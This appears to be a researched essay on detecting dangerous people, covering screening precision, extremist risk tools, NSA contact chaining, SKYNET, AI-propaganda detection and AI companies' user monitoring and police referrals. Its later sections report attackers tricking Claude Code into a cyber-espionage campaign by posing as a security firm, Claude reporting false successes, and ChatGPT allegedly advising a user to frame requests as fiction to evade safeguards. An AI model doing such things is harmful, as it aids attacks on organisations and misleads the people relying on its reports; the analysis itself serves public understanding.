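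Low precision is easier to bear when flags can be checked quickly. If an officer can clear a flag in an hour, about 60 officers could deal with 100,000 false alarms in a year. If each flag takes a week, the job needs about 2,200 officers. But a check can be too light to achieve anything. Lowrance and Pfaff describe how, on 11 September 2001, the computer system that screened airline passengers selected ten of the 19 hijackers. The only consequence was that staff held back their checked luggage until they had boarded. Some of the hijackers' hand luggage also set off alarms, but the staff who checked it found nothing suspicious.

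### Why more data may not help

After those attacks, US agencies considered searching very large collections of personal records for signs of terrorist planning. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) argued that this could not work because there were too few examples to learn from. Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They pointed out that companies looking for credit card fraud can study thousands of known cases a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happened once or twice every few years and differed from one another. Even retailers, who have millions of examples, are wrong about more than 90 per cent of the people they pick as likely customers, though each mistake costs them only about a dollar for a wasted letter.

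Without examples, software can still look for anything unusual. Jonas and Harper object that terrorists could defeat it by behaving as normally as possible, and that many innocent people are unusual in some way. More records about each person would give the software more oddities to find without helping it identify which ones matter.

Jonas and Harper's main case is a search by Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint. Shortly after the September 11 attacks, he searched by computer for people in America whose characteristics, including ethnicity and religion, he thought might suggest links to terrorism. One early search returned 32,000 names. He eventually listed the 1,200 people he considered most threatening, and five of them were hijackers. Jonas and Harper describe this as a false positive rate of more than 99 per cent, but that figure is the share of the list that was wrong.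 In the terms used here, the list had a precision of 0.4 per cent and a false positive rate of only about 1 in 250,000 Americans.

The list would have been a remarkable result before the attacks, and a police force could have checked 1,200 people. But Asher made it when the hijackers and their methods were already known, so we can't tell from it how well he would have done against different plotters using a different method. It also missed 14 of the 19 hijackers.

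The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) likewise called fully automated searches "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". The council, which advises the US government on science, stressed that investigators rarely have the "ground truth", meaning reliable knowledge of who is a terrorist, against which to test their software. It judged the science of inferring people's mental states from their behaviour or physiology to be reasonably strong for simple emotions, weak for deception and non-existent for terrorist intent.

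The council saw more promise in searching for specific patterns. Investigators might look for preparations like those made for an earlier attack, or for steps that anyone attacking a particular target would find hard to avoid. Terrorists could change their methods in response, but they would then have to rely on ones they had not tried before. The council suggested adding records like those of the September 11 hijackers to a large database and checking whether the software finds them. It regarded this as a minimum test, since software that finds a known plot may still miss a new one.

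More surveillance can make a detector worse. Pollanen considers a tool that counts recorded warning signs, such as past arrests. If police watch one community more closely, its harmless members collect more of these signs, and the tool wrongly flags more people there. Its precision is lower for that community even if the true rate of violence is the same everywhere. In one of his calculated examples, precision differs sixfold. The result depends on simplifying assumptions, particularly that closer policing does not also add warning signs to the records of dangerous people. Pollanen notes that the gap may be smaller if it does.

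### How well experts predict extremist violence

Psychologists and police who assess suspected extremists have an easier task, because somebody has already picked out the suspect. They often use a structured checklist and then make their own overall judgement. The most studied checklist, the TRAP-18, has eight warning behaviours, such as making a direct threat, and ten background characteristics, such as a personal grievance.

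*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan et al., 2025) reviewed 20 studies of six such tools, covering 1,106 people. No study assessed people first and then waited to see who became violent. The studies that tested the link with violence scored people whose outcomes were already known, so researchers may have seen warning signs more readily in the files of those who had attacked. The review's search ended in 2021, but it also considered several later papers and found none that assessed people before their outcomes were known. Clesle et al. (2024), whose review included computer algorithms, also found that evidence on prediction was seldom available.

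In hindsight, TRAP-18 scores correlate strongly with violence. Four studies with 238 people in total found an average correlation of 0.62, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Established tools for predicting sexual or other violence reach only about 0.4 to 0.5, so Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues suspect that biased samples may have inflated the result. The correlation also varied between studies, from 0.21 to 0.82. The highest figure came from 44 homeless people with severe mental illness. The two who had committed extremist violence both scored higher than the other 42, but two cases are far too few to establish how well the tool works.

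None of these studies reports how often the TRAP-18 wrongly flags people who would never attack, so nobody can calculate its precision. Assessors can also disagree about the same case. Researchers usually agree well, but when 33 trained practitioners scored two cases with a different tool, the ERG22+, their agreement was only 0.47 and 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Even among people with a record of violent extremism, only about 3 per cent reoffend in that way. If a tool had a likelihood ratio of 6, the top of Pollanen's range for court tools, about one in six of the people it flagged would reoffend. Good studies are also hard to do, because so few people reoffend that a researcher could follow hundreds of them for years and see only a handful of attacks. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues still consider the tools useful as checklists for professionals, but say that nobody should base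 an important security decision on them alone.

### Tests of software and language models

Software can now apply such checklists quickly. Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025), in *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, gave one anonymised case to two experts and to ChatGPT-4o, with a short guide to the TRAP-18. The model took less than two minutes, and the experts took two and a half to three hours. All three agreed on every warning behaviour. They agreed less on the background characteristics, where the two experts also differed from each other. When the researchers reworded one item in the guide, the model changed its answers on two others as well. One of the paper's four authors owns the TRAP-18 and earns income from it.

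The experiment tested whether a model could fill in the form as an expert would, not whether the completed form predicts violence. Newer models would probably fill it in more consistently, but studies of what happened to the people assessed would still be missing.

*Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (Lane, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, built at the defence company QinetiQ, that tries to recognise dangerous people from their words. It learned from 839 quotations by terrorists, extremists, campaigners and politicians on Wikiquote, and correctly detected extremism 81 per cent of the time and terrorism 97 per cent. But telling well-known terrorists from politicians is much easier than finding an unknown plotter among millions of people. If the program wrongly flagged even 3 per cent of harmless people, it would raise about three million false alarms in a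 population of 100 million.

Ordinary social media posts are harder to judge, even for people. For *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025), three people labelled each of 30,000 posts as violent or not. They disagreed about 676, or just over 2 per cent, often because they could not tell whether a threat was serious or a joke. When labellers disagree this often, it is difficult to show that a detector errs only once in 11,000 cases.

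Error rates in scam detection, a similar task, give some idea of how accurate current systems are. The system in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of ordinary conversations, about 300 times the rate that Bostrom's hundred-to-one ratio allows. It also wrongly flagged five of 76 harmless conversations that resembled scams (6.6 per cent). These errors are tolerable in a scam detector because the user can ignore a mistaken warning.

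### A flag as a reason to look

Defenders of these methods reply that a flag is meant only as a reason to look more closely. Taipale (2007), answering Jonas and Harper in testimony to the US Senate, argued that counterterrorism needs predictive tools and that good design can reconcile them with privacy. Lowrance and Pfaff want AI to combine weak signals from different stages of a plot, such as surveillance of a target and the purchase of supplies, and to pass the results to human analysts. The National Research Council partly agrees. It thinks data mining can help investigators decide where to spend their time, provided nobody makes an arrest or denies a person's rights on that basis alone.

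A detector with low precision can still be useful. The one in the worked example reduces the search from 100 million people to about 100,000 and keeps nine-tenths of the plotters. Each person it flags is about 900 times as likely to be dangerous as a person picked at random. Whether the detector is worth using depends on what happens to the people it flags. Spending an hour checking records the police already hold on each person may be reasonable, but raiding or imprisoning them is not, because 1,100 people would suffer it for each plotter. As the council points out, even a closer look means examining the private information of people who are mostly innocent.

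A closer look at the people the software flagged also won't find the ten plotters it missed. To find them, the police need another starting point, such as a tip or a known suspect. Jonas and Harper would focus on such leads, since US authorities suspected two of the September 11 hijackers before the attacks and knew that they had entered the country.

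## Finding suspects through their connections

People who plot together have to communicate, so a known suspect's contacts are much more likely to be plotters than people picked at random. Suppose a suspect has 75 telephone contacts and belongs to a cell of ten people who all phone one another. Nine of the 75 are plotters, or 12 per cent, compared with perhaps one in a million in the general population. This advantage is the main reason to search through connections, but it shrinks quickly as the search extends to contacts of contacts and beyond.

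### What a graph of calls can show

In mathematics, a *graph* is a set of points with lines joining some of them. In a graph of calls, each point is a telephone number, and a line joins two numbers if one has called the other. The example below combines two from the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency that reviews counterterrorism measures. Number A belongs to a known suspect, who talks to B, D, E and F. B also talks to C, and E also talks to F.

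| Number | Steps from A | Direct contacts | Pairs of other numbers it connects (out of 10) | Belongs to a triangle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 2 | 4 | No |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| E | 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| F | 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |

The second column gives the *distance* from the suspect. The next two columns measure *centrality*, or how important a number's position is. One counts direct contacts, and the other, *betweenness*, counts the pairs of other numbers whose shortest connection runs through this one. B, E and F have two contacts each, but only B connects other people, since C can reach the rest of the graph only through B. If C is also a suspect, B may be carrying messages between C and the first suspect, or may be a dentist who treats them both.

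A, E and F all talk to one another. In a larger graph, software uses *community detection* to look for groups with many lines between their members and few leading out. The times of calls can add to the evidence. If E and F always talk around the time one of them is in touch with A, investigators have a reason to investigate them before D.

Accounts can also be connected without contacting one another. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) explains how researchers first connect each social media account to its actions, such as sharing a particular link, and then connect any two accounts that took the same action. Community detection on the resulting graph finds groups of accounts that act alike. The method assumes, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) points out, that genuine users show some individuality, so a group whose members show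 none may be working together.

### How fast contacts multiply

*Contact chaining* means starting from one suspect and following links to the suspect's contacts, then to those people's contacts, and so on. If each person has *k* new contacts, the search reaches *k*ʰ people at step *h*. If *k* is 75, it reaches 5,625 people at the second step and 421,875 at the third.

Suppose the suspect in the cell of ten phones only one other member, who phones the remaining eight. Those eight are then among the 5,625 people two steps from the suspect, or about one in 700. If they were three steps away, they would be about one in 53,000 of the people at that distance. That is still a higher proportion than one in a million, but it is poor evidence against any particular person.

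Phone numbers that many people call make the problem worse. A popular takeaway restaurant is one step from thousands of customers, so any two customers are only two steps apart. Technicians at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications, could remove such numbers before analysts searched the records.

### The US telephone records programme

The largest public test of contact chaining is the NSA programme that Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013. The agency had collected American telephone records in bulk since late 2001, at first on the president's authority and from 2006 under court orders that cited Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Certain telephone companies handed over nearly all their call records every day. Each record included the two numbers, the time and the length of the call, but not its content. The NSA kept the records for five years.

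Every search of this database had to start from a particular number, and one of 22 designated officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with terrorism. An analyst could then see the numbers up to three steps away. From late 2012, the court also let the NSA run all the approved searches automatically and put the results in a second database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without suspecting the person they looked up. The NSA used just under 300 starting numbers in 2012. The board calculated that if every number had 75 contacts, the store would hold records involving more than 120 million telephone numbers. Overlap between the suspects' contacts would lower this figure, but the suspicion rule clearly protected far fewer people than it seemed to.

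The intelligence agencies argued that bulk collection had three advantages. It was fast, because the records were already in the database when a suspect was identified, whereas requests to each company might take days or longer. It covered five years, while companies had to keep records for only 18 months. It also showed the second and third steps of a suspect's connections at once. An investigator who had to request a contact's records separately might never bother, and so never discover that person's own contacts.

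After Snowden's disclosures, the agencies listed 54 counterterrorism successes to which their surveillance programmes had contributed. The board used classified files to examine the twelve that involved the telephone records. In five, the records had helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection. In most of the others, they duplicated what the FBI had found by other means. The board found no case in which the telephone records programme had directly helped discover an unknown plot or stop an attack, and only one in which it had arguably identified an unknown suspect.

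That suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect connection between his phone number and a Somali number it was tracking for links to the militant group al-Shabaab. Moalin and three others had been sending the group money, and a court convicted them in 2013. Prosecutors did not charge any of them with planning an attack. The FBI had investigated Moalin before and closed the case, and his number had already come up in other investigations, so the board thought agents might have found him anyway. It conceded that conventional methods might have been slower or less likely to notice the connection.

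In 2009, the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when somebody in the United States emailed him for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who was plotting to bomb the New York subway. The NSA's bulk database of telephone records later supplied a number for one of his accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about. Investigators found the plot through a connection to a known suspect, and they didn't need everybody else's call records to do it.

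Supporters of the programme also pointed to Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers. In early 2000 the NSA listened to his calls to an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen without knowing that he was making them from San Diego. A database of all American calls could have shown where he was. The board replied that the NSA already had the safe house's number and could have asked the telephone companies who was calling it. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had a US visa but did not tell the FBI.

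Some officials fell back on comparing the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having even if there has never been a fire. This argument deserves some weight, since major plots are so rare that seven years without a success proves little. But the programme gave no warning of the plots during those years against the subway, an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and Times Square. The board concluded that the programme had shown "minimal value" and that Section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis for it. According to *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze*, key findings on the programme's value divided the five members three to two. A separate review group appointed by President Obama had already judged that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks", as the Cato Institute recounts.

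In 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of call records. Phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those of a specific target and of the target's contacts, up to two steps away. In 2018 the agency had only 11 targets, according to FCW, a publication about government technology. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's review of the new programme found that the agency received 434 million call records that year, some of them duplicates, involving more than 19 million different numbers. That is about 1.7 million numbers per target, some 300 times as many as two steps would give if each person had 75 contacts. Business lines used for marketing probably explain part of the difference.

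The results were again meagre. The programme cost over $100 million and led to 15 intelligence reports. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail* (Setzer, 2020) notes that only two of these gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led agents to vet a person and take no further action, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The data also contained repeated errors. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 and decommissioned the equipment, and Congress let the legal authority lapse in March 2020.

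These results are strong evidence against collecting everyone's records, but much weaker evidence against tracing a known suspect's connections. The database added so little mainly because the FBI could already trace those connections with targeted requests.

### SKYNET

Call records can also be searched without following links. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces NSA slides, leaked by Snowden, about a 2012 attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The analysts had data on about 55 million phones in Pakistan and looked for owners who behaved like known couriers. They deliberately did no contact chaining and instead used software to compare 80 features of how people travelled and used their phones. This made their method closer to the detectors that search a whole population for suspicious behaviour.

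The analysts knew of only seven couriers. They left out one at a time, trained the software on the other six and a sample of 100,000 random phones, and checked whether it could find the one they had left out. They assumed the random phones belonged to innocent people. With the threshold set to miss half the couriers, the best early version wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones. The analysts then added phones from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and that share fell to 0.008 per cent.

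Across 55 million phones, 0.18 per cent is about 99,000 people and 0.008 per cent is 4,400. Nobody knows how many couriers there were. If there were 100, the better version would find 50 of them, and about 1 per cent of the people it flagged would be couriers.

Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reports that the data scientist Patrick Ball objected that there were too few known terrorists to train and test such software. He added that the test would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for both. The slides describe holding each courier out of the training, so the second objection does not seem to apply to the seven. The first does, because finding four out of seven, for example, is compatible with a true detection rate between about 18 and 90 per cent. If the seven worked in the same network, the software may also have learned that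 network's habits rather than those of couriers in general. The extra phones are also weak evidence, because the analysts had kept only those with "interesting" travel patterns, and travel was one of the things the software looked for.

The analysts also found that the NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, while a random selection would have included fewer than one monitored phone. The scores therefore did better than chance, but they may have reflected the agency's existing suspicions. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda and give his number on a terrorism watch list, according to The Intercept (2015). A reporter who travels to meet militants can easily look like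 a courier in metadata.

Some press reports linked SKYNET to American drone strikes. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that the software chose targets by itself, and more likely that people used such analysis as one of several sources. The slides describe the results as preliminary. They are evidence of a weak test of the detector, and do not establish that anyone was killed because of the detector.

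### Why lone attackers are harder to find

Contact chaining works best against organisations, because their members need money, instructions and supplies from one another, and one careless member can expose the rest. Moalin, for example, was in touch with al-Shabaab, and Zazi wrote to al-Qaeda. But someone planning an attack alone may have no contact with other dangerous people. In the graph above, D could be planning an attack and would still look like the least interesting of A's contacts. If D had never called A, no search starting from A would find D.

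The other measures don't help find a lone attacker either, because such a person doesn't link other people to each other, belong to a tight group of plotters or synchronize their actions with anyone else's. This is a serious limitation if Bostrom is right to worry about technologies that one person could use without help.

Groups can also hide their links by meeting in person or using a service that investigators cannot see. If investigators can see only a random half of a group's links, they will see both links in a particular two-step chain only a quarter of the time. A statement in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report on the later telephone programme attributes part of the programme's low yield to changes in technology.

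### Online communities

Groups that want customers or recruits cannot hide so thoroughly. *TeleHunt* (2026) presents a tool that starts from known addresses on the messaging service Telegram and follows links outwards to find criminal communities. Of the 6,022 communities in its labelled collection, 3,471 (58 per cent) dealt in cybercrime, mostly fraud tools and cyberattacks. The searches seldom returned to communities already found, which suggests that many more remained undiscovered. The 58 per cent is a share of communities and does not measure how many of the 2.4 million users in the data are criminals.

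Researchers have mapped far-right Telegram channels in a similar way, by following forwarded messages. But the starting points strongly affect what such a search finds. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) started with six channels that covered wars and geopolitics from different perspectives. Only three forwarded other channels' messages, and all three were pro-Russian or belonged to what the researchers call "alternative geopolitics". The search therefore found too many channels of that kind, and the researchers had to look for other perspectives separately.

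### Accounts run by AI

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then tested whether software could find AI-written propaganda campaigns. They took real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels and added five to 20 fake channels that mixed invented stories with ordinary-looking posts. Because they had created the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should flag.

The older detection methods were easy to defeat. Software that looked for identical text found every copy-and-paste campaign but did no better than chance when the AI reworded each post. Software that looked for simultaneous posting failed once the channels spread their posts over six hours. A third method compared the meaning of posts, even between English and Russian. It separated the campaign from the real channels almost perfectly when each fake channel posted its story four times a day. When the fake channels posted once a day and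 their stories were vaguer, it still ranked most fake channels as more suspicious than most real ones, but at most one of the ten it ranked highest was fake.

With the threshold low enough to catch 80 per cent of the channels in the quietest campaign, where each channel wrote in its own style, the software also wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of real channels. It wrongly flagged 30 per cent of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the percentages are uncertain. The rates probably differ because some real channels repeat the same sources and so resemble a campaign.

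Detection became much harder when AI also ran the ordinary channels. In a simulated Telegram, these channels all used the same model and reacted to the same news, and by the detector's measure they resembled one another about 40 times as much as real channels did. The method based on meaning did only slightly better than chance and flagged more than half of the innocent channels. A real population of agents would probably use several models and so be more varied, which means this may be close to a worst case. But the result undermines the assumption that genuine users can be recognised by how they differ from one another.

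Two studies looked for connected agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) checked 174,458 active agents for abnormal traffic, bursts of activity, duplicate content and synchronised posting. It classed the 66 per cent that showed at least one of these signs as coordinated "puppets". *Agents in the Wild* (2026) checked 27,270 agents for signs that one operator controlled several of them, such as identical posts or names that differed only by a number, and found at least one sign in 13.7 per cent. The two studies used different samples and tests, so both figures may be reasonable, but neither is a reliable count of agents under common control.

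*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real influence campaigns without direct human control. So an investigator who finds a cluster of coordinated accounts would still need other evidence, such as login or payment records, to find out whether one person runs them.

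## AI companies as watchers of their users

An AI company holds the login and payment records that could tie a group of accounts to one person, and it can usually read the requests made from each account. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies use this access to look for dangerous users. Sometimes they make a *referral*, which means passing information about a user to the police without being ordered to. Decisions about referrals drew little public attention until February 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

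### From a conversation to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, posted on 28 April 2026, is the fullest public account of the process. Software first examines what users write and how they behave. It includes *classifiers*, which sort text into categories such as threatening and harmless, and AI models that reason about a conversation. It also includes blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

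A trained employee then reads each flagged conversation in context and reviews the account's behaviour over time, since a message that seems harmless by itself may be part of a worrying pattern. The employee can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, which happens in only a small share of cases. Investigators rate the risk against set criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. If the investigators find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

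OpenAI can ban a user for breaking its rules, but it refers a user to law enforcement only if it sees a risk to other people. It can therefore ban someone it considers dangerous without reporting them. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to appeal a referral.

*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes an earlier form of intervention that OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

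OpenAI's threshold for referring users to the police has changed over time. In August 2025 it said only that it "may" refer an imminent threat. Al-Sibai reported that even this angered many users, because they had not realised that anyone was scanning their conversations. Anthropic has published much less. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complains that Anthropic's policies state what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly or by what standard. Google's general privacy policy has long allowed it to share personal information to protect public safety.

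| Company | Threshold for telling the police | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | May tell them |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Will tell them |
| Anthropic | None that Brinsa could find | May tell them |
| Google (general policy) | A good-faith belief that sharing is reasonably necessary to protect its users or the public | May tell them |

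The change from "may" to "will" is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's staff still decide what counts as imminent and credible. All three policies give the company wide discretion, but outsiders can at least hold OpenAI to the standard in its policy.

OpenAI treats suicidal intent differently from threats to others. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that when a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT recommends professional help and the company does not contact the police. This encourages people in distress to keep talking, but a suicidal user may also be a danger to others. Some mass killers, including the one in Canada, intend to die or kill themselves afterwards.

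### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI's account of what it knew comes mainly from a letter that O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, sent to Canada's AI minister two weeks later. In June 2025 the company's software flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not tell the police, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

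According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a ChatGPT user described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the police, but management decided against it.

The reason for that decision is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on 30 complaints filed in September by people who were at the school. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the head of that team took part in the decision or that public relations played any role. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

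OpenAI says in the letter that it would refer the same account today. Some months earlier it had made its criteria "more flexible", so that a user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon and a time before the company acts. This suggests the old threshold was at fault, not only the reviewers' judgement. But OpenAI made this judgement about the account when it already knew what she had done, and a killer's messages are much easier to recognise in hindsight.

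The police can do most to prevent an attack when it is still months away, but at that stage the plotter may not have chosen a target or a date, so the threat may not count as imminent. In June 2025 the shooting was still eight months away. A company that waits for signs of imminent danger will have better evidence and fewer false alarms, but it will leave the police little time to act.

The ban probably made her harder to watch, because OpenAI could no longer monitor the account its staff knew about and she carried on with another. According to *Parliament to address AI safety* (The Canadian Press, 2026), the magazine *Mother Jones* later reported that ChatGPT had allegedly described to her how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised her to present her questions as fiction to get around its safeguards.

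OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, had said the company had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. A referral would have given the police a chance to investigate, but nobody can know whether they would have found enough to act on.

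### Referrals since the shooting

Two cases from the late summer and autumn of 2026, whose timelines Brinsa compiled from press reports, show how Anthropic handles threats. In one, a user in San Francisco told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company banned him and called the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, more than three and a half days later. He told a newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. Anthropic said its process had worked as intended, but several days is a long delay if a threat is imminent.

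About six weeks later, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude early one Saturday that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, employees read them and the company told the police, who arrested her at home. She faces a felony charge of making a written threat. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary. Wilkins (2026) adds in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that she apparently did not know that employees could read her messages.

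Her explanation may matter in court because Florida's law covers written threats only if they are sent in a way that lets another person see them. A chat that Anthropic's employees can read might qualify, unlike a note kept in a locked drawer. If a court agrees, the company's monitoring will have helped make the chat an offence, as well as providing the evidence.

We can't judge from these two cases whether Anthropic's threshold for reporting users is right, because the user who was charged might never have gone on to attack anyone, and the San Francisco user who remains free might have been dangerous. Anthropic also doesn't publish how many similar conversations its staff read and decided not to report.

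OpenAI said in its 30 October post, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026" and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not say in the post which countries received the referrals, what kinds of threat they concerned, how many led to arrests or how many it had made in earlier quarters.

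O'Leary puts ChatGPT's audience at hundreds of millions. If it had 500 million users, OpenAI reported about one in 2.5 million of them during the quarter. That is a small share, but OpenAI now volunteers information about half as often as governments request it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, or about 400 a quarter. Only 146 of the 794 sought the content of conversations.

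The October post links to two news reports as evidence that referrals work. One covers a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other covers a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom the police accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He must have entered custody around 20 June, so OpenAI reported him before the quarter its figure covers.

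The farmer's lawyer says that he is innocent and that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If OpenAI did leave out the replies, the omission is serious. A violent sentence can mean something different when it answers a chatbot's question in a role-playing game than when the user writes it unprompted. The replies may also show whether the model encouraged the user, and a company facing lawsuits has a reason not to volunteer that information.

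OpenAI promises to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that outsiders can't currently check OpenAI's figure of over 200 referrals. The report would help most if it gave the outcome of each referral and the number of serious cases that staff reviewed but did not refer. Even then, it could not count the dangerous users whom the software never flagged, and without an estimate of their number, nobody can say how much of the danger the companies detect.

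### Organised misuse

Companies look for organised groups in a different way, because a group that uses AI to break into computers leaves a record of actions, such as thousands of requests, commands sent to real machines and several accounts used against the same targets. A lone plotter's account may contain only words, and the reviewer has to guess what they mean.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes attackers who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic first noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. It concluded with high confidence that the attackers worked for the Chinese state.

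The attackers built a system that gave Claude one small task at a time. They told Claude it worked for a legitimate security firm and was testing a client's defences. Claude then inspected the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. At its busiest, the system sent several requests a second, far faster than a human team could work.

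This method is hard for a classifier to catch if it judges each request separately, because security firms also scan networks and test passwords, often with help from AI. The campaign becomes visible only when someone looks at the requests together and sees their speed, the range of targets and the lack of any client who agreed to a test.

Anthropic took ten days to work out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them, warning affected organisations and contacting the authorities. That is quick for an espionage investigation, but a system making several requests a second can do a lot of damage in ten days, and the attackers had already broken into some targets.

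The company could see a great deal because so much of the work passed through Claude. It could not see what the group did with other companies' models, how its members chose the targets, or what they did with the stolen data after it left the system. Claude's reports to the attackers sometimes included passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so investigators reading the record could not assume that the successes it reported were real.

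Outsiders cannot verify much of this account. Several security researchers criticised Anthropic for not publishing technical indicators, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other defenders could have used to look for the same group. Anthropic also did not publish its evidence for blaming China.

Companies use similar methods against propaganda. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a Russian operation with a fake "think tank" in Latin America, and to an Iranian one that had placed almost 100 articles under invented names. In such cases, a mistaken ban does less harm than a mistaken police raid, and investigators can check their suspicions against published articles or a victim's logs. Companies are therefore better justified in acting against organised misuse than in acting on their judgment of what one troubled person intends.

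### Whether the law should require reports

British Columbia wants the law to require AI companies to report violent content to the police. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed Canada's new online safety bill in June but objected that it lacks this requirement, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In the United States, 21 state and local prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on 3 December to ask for voluntary changes. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that they want the companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams.

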